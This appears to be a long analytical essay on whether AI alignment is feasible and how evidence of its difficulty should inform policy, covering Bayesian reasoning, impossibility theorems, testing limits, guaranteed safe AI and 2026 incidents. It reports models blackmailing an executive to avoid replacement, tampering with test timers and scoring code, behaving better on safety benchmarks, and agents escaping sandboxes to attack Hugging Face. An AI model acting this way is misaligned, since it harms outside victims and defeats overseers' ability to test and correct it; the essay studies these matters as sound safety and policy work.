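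He wants researchers to build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately misalign in order to study misalignment and test ways of detecting and repairing it. He considers this work critical for showing that the hard problems are real and convincing the rest of the world to invest in them, even when it teaches researchers nothing about solving them. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid result can make people notice a risk, but one staged scenario is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in real use, and weaker evidence of whether developers could prevent it.

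### How much a failure shows

Failed research is weaker evidence than it may seem, because researchers also fail for years at problems that people eventually solve. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is infeasible in the time available. Five years of research then produce no solution. The official thinks this was 90 percent likely if alignment is infeasible, but also 50 percent likely if it is feasible, since five years may simply have been too short. By Bayes' rule, the chance that alignment is infeasible is now

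(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%.

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which here is only 1.8. Another five years of ordinary failure, with the same likelihoods, would raise the 31 percent only to about 45. A finding ten times as likely if alignment is infeasible as if it is feasible would raise a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of 10 to 4, about 71 percent. One such finding might be that hidden goals survive every known training method, and survive more often in more capable models. Researchers who want to inform governments should therefore look for results that would be surprising if alignment were feasible.

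Whether a 31 percent chance of infeasibility justifies restraint depends on how much restraint sacrifices. Suppose restraint prevents a loss of 100 units if alignment is infeasible and achieves nothing if it is feasible. If restraint sacrifices 50 units, it is worthwhile only when the chance of infeasibility is above 50 percent, so the official needs the stronger finding. If it sacrifices 25, the 31 percent chance after five failed years is enough. If it sacrifices 10, the official should have acted at 20 percent, without waiting for more research.

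Research can provide evidence that alignment is infeasible only if different results would have suggested that it is feasible. With the official's numbers, a successful five years would have lowered the estimate from 20 percent to about 5. If a research group would report that alignment is hard whatever it found, its report should not change anyone's mind. The 2023 writer acknowledged that demonstrating difficulty convincingly is a different aim from understanding it, though they expected progress on one to help greatly with the other. Hubinger's estimates show that evidence can be reassuring. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1 to 5 percent.

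Apparent success can also mislead. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, because a capable misaligned model could behave as if it were aligned during tests. Suppose the official now thinks that research has a 40 percent chance of seeming to succeed even if alignment is infeasible. Apparent success then lowers the official's estimate that alignment is infeasible from 20 percent only to about 17, and failure raises it only to about 23, so the official learns very little from five years of research. Anthropic hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, can distinguish an aligned model from one that is pretending to be aligned. It says this is very difficult, but thinks it would be nearly impossible by other means. *How difficult is AI alignment* describes a scale of difficulty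 on which verifying alignment gets harder at each step, so good evidence is likely to be scarcest in the cases where governments need it most.

AI systems might speed up the search for evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks automated research would be extremely useful for "generating evidence of danger", even in cases where neither human nor automated researchers can safely find a solution. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that an automated research programme could produce a catastrophically misleading assessment that convinces people a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Governments that relied on such a programme for warnings might be falsely reassured.

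### Who has to prove what

Premise 3 assumes that governments need proof of infeasibility before they act. Many people think developers should instead have to show that a system is safe before building it. Campaigners would then only have to point out that nobody knows how to show that yet.

When MIRI announced its change of strategy in January 2024, Wei Dai asked why it relied so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard, since policymakers had no way to tell whether that was true. MIRI's side replied that policymakers can much more easily check three weaker claims: the problem is currently unsolved, experts do not agree on how to solve it, and most leaders in the field see a serious chance that they won't solve it in time. A legislator could confirm these by asking a dozen experts, but no survey could establish that a solution is generations away.

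The person replying would not drop the stronger claim, because they believed it and would be much less keen on government intervention without it. They also thought major progress on alignment, if it ever came, should make MIRI less confident about a shutdown.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses halting whole categories of work until people can be highly confident that they are safe. If some systems are intrinsically unsafe, the halt on them could be permanent, without anyone first having to prove that they could never be safe. Anthropic similarly writes that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not.

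Governments do not have to accept this principle. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that policymakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that year that policies involving a strong commitment should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. A halt to frontier development would be about as strong a commitment as a government could make. Campaigners therefore have to persuade officials to shift the burden of proof, and evidence that alignment is hard would help them.

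Even if the burden of proof is on developers, someone has to judge whether they have met it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR finds that one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used its models. METR thinks the survey gives little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR only had to show that Anthropic's argument was too weak, not that the models were dangerous. That is a smaller technical task than showing that alignment is infeasible, and reviewers can finish it before a model is out of date.

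The burden-of-proof argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that governments must wait for proof of infeasibility, but it works less well for a long halt. "Nobody knows how to do this safely" might justify two years of restraint, but a government that had given up the benefits of AGI for ten years would want to know whether researchers were getting any closer. It would need evidence of how difficult alignment is to decide whether to continue the halt, spend more on research, or make the ban permanent.

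### Researchers who leave or stay silent

Policymakers get this evidence from people in the field, and those who conclude that alignment is hopeless are less likely to stay in the field and report it. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* names three possible sources of bias. People's backgrounds and temperaments affect their judgement. People who think the problem is far too easy or far too hard tend to go into other fields. Those who stay may have jobs or social status that depend on the problem being neither too easy nor too hard.

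Suppose 40 of 100 researchers come to believe that alignment is infeasible, and 30 of them leave the field. A survey of the remaining 70 would show that about 14 percent are pessimists, instead of 40 percent. If five of the ten remaining pessimists hid their views to protect their careers, the figure would fall to about 7 percent, and policymakers would probably dismiss the remaining pessimists as outliers.

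In 2019 Wei Dai knew of at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they thought safe, competitive AI was too difficult to achieve, or at least that the organisation's approach would not work. Another researcher had told him privately that they had little idea how their work would eventually contribute, but as far as he knew, they had never said so publicly. Another participant in the discussion said their impressions were quite different. Two anecdotes cannot show how common such silence is, though people who keep their doubts private are hard to count by any method.

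The choice of research topics can distort the evidence too. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critique from December 2024, argues that the field selects for people who work on easy problems, and that even individual newcomers tend to drift away from the hard ones. If so, success on the easy problems doesn't show that the hard ones can be solved, nor does a lack of progress on the hard ones show that they are insoluble when nobody has attempted them.

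Some researchers may keep working on alignment even if they accept the evidence that it is infeasible. One person who argued that AGI safety might be impossible kept hearing in reply that nobody can stop the commercial forces behind AI, so the best anyone can do is work for the small chance that alignment succeeds. That may be a reasonable choice for a researcher, but a policymaker who sees researchers still working on alignment could easily mistake their persistence for optimism.

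Wei Dai suggested a private forum where researchers could voice such doubts frankly, and a culture that made this normal. Surveys could also include people who have left the field. Anthropic's report of August 2026 is an encouraging sign that companies might publish evidence against their own products. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that it disclosed some rather alarming information it did not have to, though he adds that the company might still be omitting the worst. It is also much easier for a business to admit mistakes than to announce that it can never make its main product safe.

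### Partial fixes and problems that leaders cannot see

Research that exposes a failure often leads to a repair, and a repaired system is easier to sell. This creates a problem for anyone who does research mainly to produce evidence that alignment is infeasible, in addition to the danger of partial progress that Krueger describes. A researcher who sets out to show that models hide their mistakes might find a way to catch half of those mistakes, and so persuade a company to release its model.

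In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai argues that the effect of research depends on who can see the problem it addresses. A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system with an unsolved legible problem, such as helping people make biological weapons. But an illegible problem won't stop them from deploying a system, because they don't know it is there.

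Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm by bringing deployment forward. Suppose a system has one legible problem that will take five years to solve and one illegible problem that will take ten. Leaders deploy it after five years, while the illegible problem is still unsolved. If researchers had instead solved the legible problem in year ten, both solutions would have been ready at deployment. Making the illegible problem legible would also lead leaders to wait ten years for both solutions. Wei Dai concludes that making such a problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

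This argument supports research that produces evidence, but only if the evidence concerns problems that leaders do not already see. It also means the best use of a researcher's time can change suddenly, because once she has convinced leaders that a problem is real, further work on solving it may hasten deployment while other problems remain hidden. Wei Dai expects organisations to find it hard to change course then, because they will have built up staff and momentum around the problem.

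Readers raised several objections. One reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid making things better in case others respond badly. Another pointed out that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a solution may be a good way to help people see the problem. Wei Dai summarises Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve legible problems in today's models to gain the knowledge and skills for less legible ones. He responds by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

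Evidence also has to suit its audience, because a company leader may understand a risk that the average voter has never heard of. One reader thought AI safety researchers and some company leaders already understood enough to see that nobody should be building AGI yet, and that the remaining task was to convince the public and other powerful people. On this view, campaigners need better communication more than new findings, and MIRI's turn to public outreach makes sense.

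Wei Dai thought MIRI concentrated too much on takeover by misaligned AI. In his view, after a breakthrough in alignment, policymakers would see no remaining reason to hold back, although other serious problems would still be unsolved. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists many of these, including the concentration of power that large economies of scale could bring and the likely advantage of attackers over defenders. After writing the list, he found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about making them all legible to the people who matter. He hoped future AI advisers might help, but they would first have to be good at philosophy, and he thought the problem of getting AI to be good at philosophy was itself largely illegible.

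The most damaging objection to the evidence argument is that leaders may deploy a system even when they clearly see its problems. One reader noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers clearly showed them a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai replied to a similar comment that his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by those that are actually likely to delay deployment. That preserves his advice about which problems to avoid solving, but it does not support premise 3, which requires leaders to accept the disadvantages of restraint once they have convincing evidence. If competition would make them deploy anyway, they need an agreement that also restrains their rivals.

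## What mathematical limits on alignment show

A mathematical proof might show that alignment is impossible in principle, which years of failed research cannot do. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several papers now apply this to AI. These papers mostly prove that no procedure can check every possible system for safety without error, which is different from proving that nobody can build a safe system. Even without such a procedure, a system could be safe, and its designers might find a proof that works for that system alone.

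### Why a perfect test for harm cannot exist

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that nobody could be certain of containing a superintelligent AI. They start from the halting problem, the problem of working out from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly for every program.

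To see why, suppose someone had a perfect halting test. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes any program's code and uses the test to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the test predicts that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops. If the contrary program receives its own code, it stops exactly when the test predicts that it won't, so the test is wrong about at least one program.

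Alfonseca and colleagues' argument then takes six steps:

1. Suppose a perfect harm test exists. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates and has no effect on the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
4. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
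5. Apply the harm test to the new program. The result also reveals whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm test.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have failed to prove it since 1742. A program could check the even numbers one by one and launch a missile if it found an exception. A perfect test for harmful programs would have to settle the conjecture before it could pass or fail this one.

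The proof so far covers programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and could take at least one harmful action. A perfect controller would have to block the machine whenever it was about to do harm and leave it alone otherwise. That requires the perfect harm test, so the controller cannot exist either. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, concludes in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a containment algorithm would be unusable.

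### Programs that engineers choose

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disagrees with the many popular accounts that presented this theorem as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. It points out that the theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, while engineers only need to understand the particular programs they run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

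Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as software for scheduling trains, but they think those restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. People would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world.

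CSER answers that a system can be very capable without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons. Designers could build an AI system that runs only programs they can analyse. CSER adds that such a system might still be hard to predict in practice because it is complicated.

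CSER is right about the logic, since nobody has shown that useful intelligence requires the ability to run programs whose behaviour is unforeseeable. But its reply shows only that this theorem does not rule out a checkable superintelligence. Engineers would still have to design one, and today's developers train large neural networks without first making them easy to analyse.

Undecidability does not always prevent people from solving the case they care about. One example is the "busy beaver" puzzle, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When their paper appeared, the best known machine with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed to run forever, though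 nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by analysing the remaining machines. Each further state makes the problem far harder.

The theorem also allows a test that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". Such a test is useful only if it rarely gives that answer for the kinds of program that engineers want to run. Engineers could also rewrite a program until the test accepted it. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They note that people use smartphones without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

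### Yampolskiy on containment and control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people could control advanced AI, and wrote in 2012 that they should never release an AI from confinement. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that confinement would probably fail too. He cites an apparent consensus among researchers on this point, and the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a simulated world from which no information leaks is "impossible, or at least pointless". If no information gets out, people learn nothing from the AI, but any channel that lets them learn from it also lets it influence them.

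Yampolskiy once suggested limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, which would make it harder for the AI to persuade people to release it. But twenty such answers can pick out one message from about a million. If people consult the AI often enough for it to be useful, it could give them a lot of information, including some chosen to mislead them.

*On Controllability of AI* also discusses a version of the halting argument and acknowledges that the argument holds only for arbitrary programs. The rest of the case against confinement depends on judgements about how persuasive or inventive a superintelligence would be, which may be correct but are not theorems. Containment matters most for a system that people cannot trust. If containment is bound to fail, people need an aligned system more, but that is little evidence about whether they can build one.

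### Three properties that a checker cannot combine

Language models in use today have fixed limits on how much text they can take in and how precisely they calculate, so the halting argument does not strictly apply to them. A checker could in principle examine every case, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by an independent researcher, deals with these systems as well as idealised ones. It considers three properties that people would want in a procedure that certifies AI systems as aligned:

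- It is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is *complete* if it certifies every aligned system.
- It is *tractable* if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three, if "aligned" means behaving correctly over an open-ended range of inputs.

Part of the argument is about computing time. In a common type of neural network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 patterns of active and inactive units, or about a million trillion trillion, and a checker may have to consider many of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A method that always did this quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems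 for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But this result is about the worst case, and people routinely solve large examples of other NP-complete problems, such as timetabling.

The other part is about evidence, and Agarwal illustrates it with a simple system. The system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a fixed threshold. It counts as aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95 percent of the possible numbers, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets "yes" from both. Since her results don't distinguish the two systems, she must either certify both, including the misaligned one, or reject both, including the aligned one.

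More tests narrow the gap but don't close it. Agarwal shows that if a tester makes *n* queries at fixed points, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems could lie where the tester wrongly rejects aligned systems across at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range. That fraction is 5 percent for nine queries and 0.05 percent for 999.

However, the argument assumes that the tester learns about a system only from its answers. Anyone who could read the two thresholds would see which system was aligned, and a tester who knew where the boundary was could tell the systems apart with one query at 0.05. Researchers can read every parameter of a neural network, so the argument about evidence applies more to testing than to inspection. Inspection still helps less than it might, because nobody knows how to use a large model's parameters to work out everything it will do, or where a tester should look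 for the dangerous cases.

Agarwal presents the result as a guide to which property people should give up:

| Property given up | What a developer can still get | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact answer, though perhaps only after a very long time | Small components with a limited range of inputs |
| Completeness | A reliable certificate for some cases and "inconclusive" for the rest | Systems that people use only under conditions they can describe in advance |
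| Soundness | A statistical estimate, which may pass a misaligned system | Almost anything, including today's frontier models |

In a small experiment on giving up completeness, Agarwal trained a toy network with about 130 parameters to keep its output above a safe minimum, then applied a checker that never gives a false certificate. The checker certified the network for 49 percent of the intended input range, but returned "inconclusive" when the area tested was 64 percent or more of the range. A user could still rely on the network within the certified area, but would need to ensure that inputs stayed inside it.

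These results come closest to showing that developers cannot align their systems and stay competitive, because a developer who insisted on an exact check might wait far longer than rivals who only tested their systems. They do not show that every useful system takes a long time to check, and a company could choose a design partly because it was quick to verify.

Some other impossibility results depend on very strict definitions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats a system as misaligned if it breaks the rules on even one of infinitely many inputs. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but behaves catastrophically on an input outside the set. Both are good reasons not to treat a test result as proof. But a strict definition also makes impossibility easier to prove,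 since a system could count as misaligned because of an input nobody will ever give it.

### What 10,000 successful tests show

Testing is what developers mostly rely on today, and its limits are easy to calculate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of every other time. The chance that it passes 10,000 tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

If *p* is 0.03 percent, this chance is about 5 percent. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent, but they cannot rule out a rate just below that. If people use the system a billion times, it could fail up to 300,000 times. That number is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number might be zero.

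To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure. This would take 95 years at one trial per second, but about five weeks with a thousand trials running at once. Money can therefore sometimes pay for enough trials, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real use.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate, they say, is probably below one per million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is three per million. Both figures hold only if road conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

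People may also search for the inputs that a random test would miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone who knows how to cause a failure can cause it often, even if it would occur only once in a billion random conversations.

Models may also behave better in tests than elsewhere. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so their scores may overstate how safe they are in ordinary use. A developer may change a model after testing it, too. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue that tests of a fixed model's answers cannot guarantee that it stays aligned after an update. They note that further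 training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can remove a model's safeguards.

### Großmann's case that alignment is not solvable

Großmann combines several of these results with experiments to argue that alignment is not solvable, apart from his claim that it would not be sufficient. He considers the main ways in which developers might ensure that a system stays aligned, and finds gaps in each:

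- Developers could verify the finished system, but in general this runs into the limits on computing time and evidence.
- They could monitor it as it runs. But Ball and colleagues have constructed models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
- They could train it to behave well. But training rewards a proxy for what people want, and a model may learn to satisfy the proxy or to behave well only when it expects the developer to train on its answers.

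Even a model that follows its rules may reveal something dangerous. In one of Großmann's examples, a user asks a model that must not attack software to write a secure chat program. The model detects an unknown flaw in a widely used library and works around it. An attacker who notices the strange workaround can guess where the flaw is. If the model wrote the program as if the flaw didn't exist, the program would be less secure.

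Großmann grants that the theorems he cites concern the worst case, and that developers may be able to solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. His arguments therefore support a more modest conclusion than his title, that nobody can currently guarantee alignment in every setting where people might use a system. Against accepting approximate alignment, he argues that rare failures add up over millions of uses, and that one failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves. These objections matter a great deal if a single failure could be irreversible, but approximate alignment may be good enough if most failures are small and people can correct them.

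### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agree that testing cannot provide enough confidence in very powerful systems, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects people will accept
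- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to produce a dangerous pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The machine would make a sequence only if the verifier showed that the risk was below an agreed limit.

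Requiring a proof of safety avoids the halting argument because the verifier does not have to judge every possible program. The verifier can reject any program that comes without a proof, including many safe ones. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short program can check one, so people could let an AI system search for proofs without trusting it.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this by learning to build the kinds of bridge they could analyse, without having a method for judging every conceivable structure.

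The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the probability that the system meets its specification is then at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99 percent over 10,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million steps. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model, or people have to stop it regularly and verify it again.

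Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, accurate world models must be too.

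That last argument has a gap, because a dangerous AI system might model the world accurately inside a neural network that nobody can read, while the verifier needs a model that people can inspect and trust. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accuracy and readability may trade off, especially for human behaviour. They suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, and the system would have to be safe in every case. But a chatbot could then give very little advice, because its users might do anything with it. Großmann likewise considers it a strong assumption that a model can be accurate enough in an open and changing environment.

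The approach is most convincing for narrow jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers could soon build computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in permitted places. Such devices would also help with coordination, because rival states could check the proofs without trusting each other. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once people have good, reusable specifications and tools, so a safe system might eventually be competitive. Their paper is a research proposal, though, and doesn't show that developers could apply the approach to a general-purpose system in time.

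### Whether there is a fixed target

A proof of safety also needs a specification, and Großmann doubts that human values can provide one. People disagree about what AI should do. Even when they agree, their behaviour is only partial evidence of what they want, and what they want changes over time. AI systems may cause some of that change. If people spend years talking to AI agents, they may come to accept more independent agents, and a system they would once have considered misaligned would then count as aligned.

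*The Alignment Trap* adds that if every group can forbid some behaviour, there may be nothing left that a system is allowed to do. For example, if 20 groups each forbid a different 5 percent of the things a system could do, everything is forbidden. This is an extreme case, because most groups would forbid many of the same things. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggest aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, which does not require everybody to hold the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but says people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

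Großmann's argument is much stronger against aligning AI with humanity as a whole than against technical alignment as defined here, which concerns only what developers and users intend. When a model METR was testing tampered with the timer instead of writing a faster kernel, nobody needed a theory of human values to see that the user did not want this. Intentions can be vague, and he warns that people could call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, but he accepts that people can judge a system against a target they fixed in advance.

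The number of people and goals can affect how hard alignment is, even if everyone's wishes are clear. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* models alignment as a process in which people and AI systems communicate until they approximately agree about a list of objectives. Nayebi proves that once there are enough participants or objectives, some extra communication is unavoidable, regardless of computing power or rationality. This gives developers a reason to align a system with a few important objectives instead of everything people value, but it does not show that the extra communication would keep a company from competing.

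### An official who asks about the next five years

An official cannot learn from any of these theorems whether developers can align the systems they build in the next five years. Turing's theorem holds whether or not they can, so learning about it should not change her estimate of their chances unless she had been counting on a perfect safety test.

She might also notice that the halting argument applies to the software in aircraft and medical devices, which governments approve without proof that it could never cause harm. A campaigner who used the argument to call for a ban on advanced AI would have to explain why AI is different, and the explanation would depend on how powerful and unpredictable AI systems are, not on the theorem. Alfonseca did not regard the result as urgent. He told the news site Synced that AGI might never arrive, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical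 exercise" (Yuan, 2021).

The results are more useful to an official who has to write rules. If she required proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe in every situation, she might unintentionally impose a permanent ban. She could instead require developers to state which inputs each safety claim covers, how likely the claim is to be wrong, and what it leaves out, which Agarwal thinks every safety claim should include. The testing calculation would help her judge the answers. A company that reported no failures in 10,000 tests and expected a billion uses would have to explain why 300,000 failures would be tolerable, or provide better evidence.

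Researchers could gather evidence about the next five years by tracking the largest and most general systems for which anyone can prove a useful safety property, and comparing their growth with that of frontier models. A widening gap would support the claim that methods that prove safety will not be ready in time. Alignment itself might still be ready, because developers might align a system well enough without being able to prove it.

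## Whether evidence of danger has changed decisions

Wei Dai's case for technical research rests on the assumption that policymakers and social movements will not accept the sacrifices of restraint without convincing evidence that alignment is infeasible. Events in the second half of 2026 tested part of this assumption. Developers stopped some of their training, withheld a model and delayed another, and members of Congress drafted stricter AI bills than before. If they acted without such evidence, the assumption is too strong, at least for restraint on that scale.

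Evidence of danger can be a theory, a laboratory demonstration, a statement by experts or a real incident. Before 2026, developers had seen many examples of the first three and continued developing AI. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no frontier developer paused. In 2025, METR reported that models were tampering with the code that scored their tests, and companies continued training more capable models.

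### July and August: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. The attack therefore increased the pressure on OpenAI, because there was now a victim outside the company, more than it added to what OpenAI could have known about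 its models. However, this is an imperfect test of whether evidence persuades, because some of the warnings may never have reached anyone with the authority to stop a training run.

OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons. It is hard to say whether the attack or the laboratory tests alone would have been enough to prompt the pause.

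OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. On Christiano's measure, work that costs $120 with monitoring and $100 without it is 83 percent efficient. That is much closer to the small gap he thinks society can handle than to the tenfold gap he thinks would be too large, although it doesn't count the delays. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

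On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis covers how the agents collaborated on the attack, but the warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of them. OpenAI was fairly frank in that account, concluding that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security when it could have blamed the test environment alone.

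Other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models: Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Similar failures at four companies are stronger evidence of a common problem than a failure at one. But they don't show that the problem can't be solved, because all four companies may just have tested powerful models in badly secured environments.

### September: a second pause and a shelved model

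On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Safeguards adopted after an earlier incident caught this one quickly, but people were slower to act on the warning. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they took about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

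OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and letting them use tools. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in some cases, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

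OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI thus decided for itself when it had enough evidence to resume, and the public found out three weeks later.

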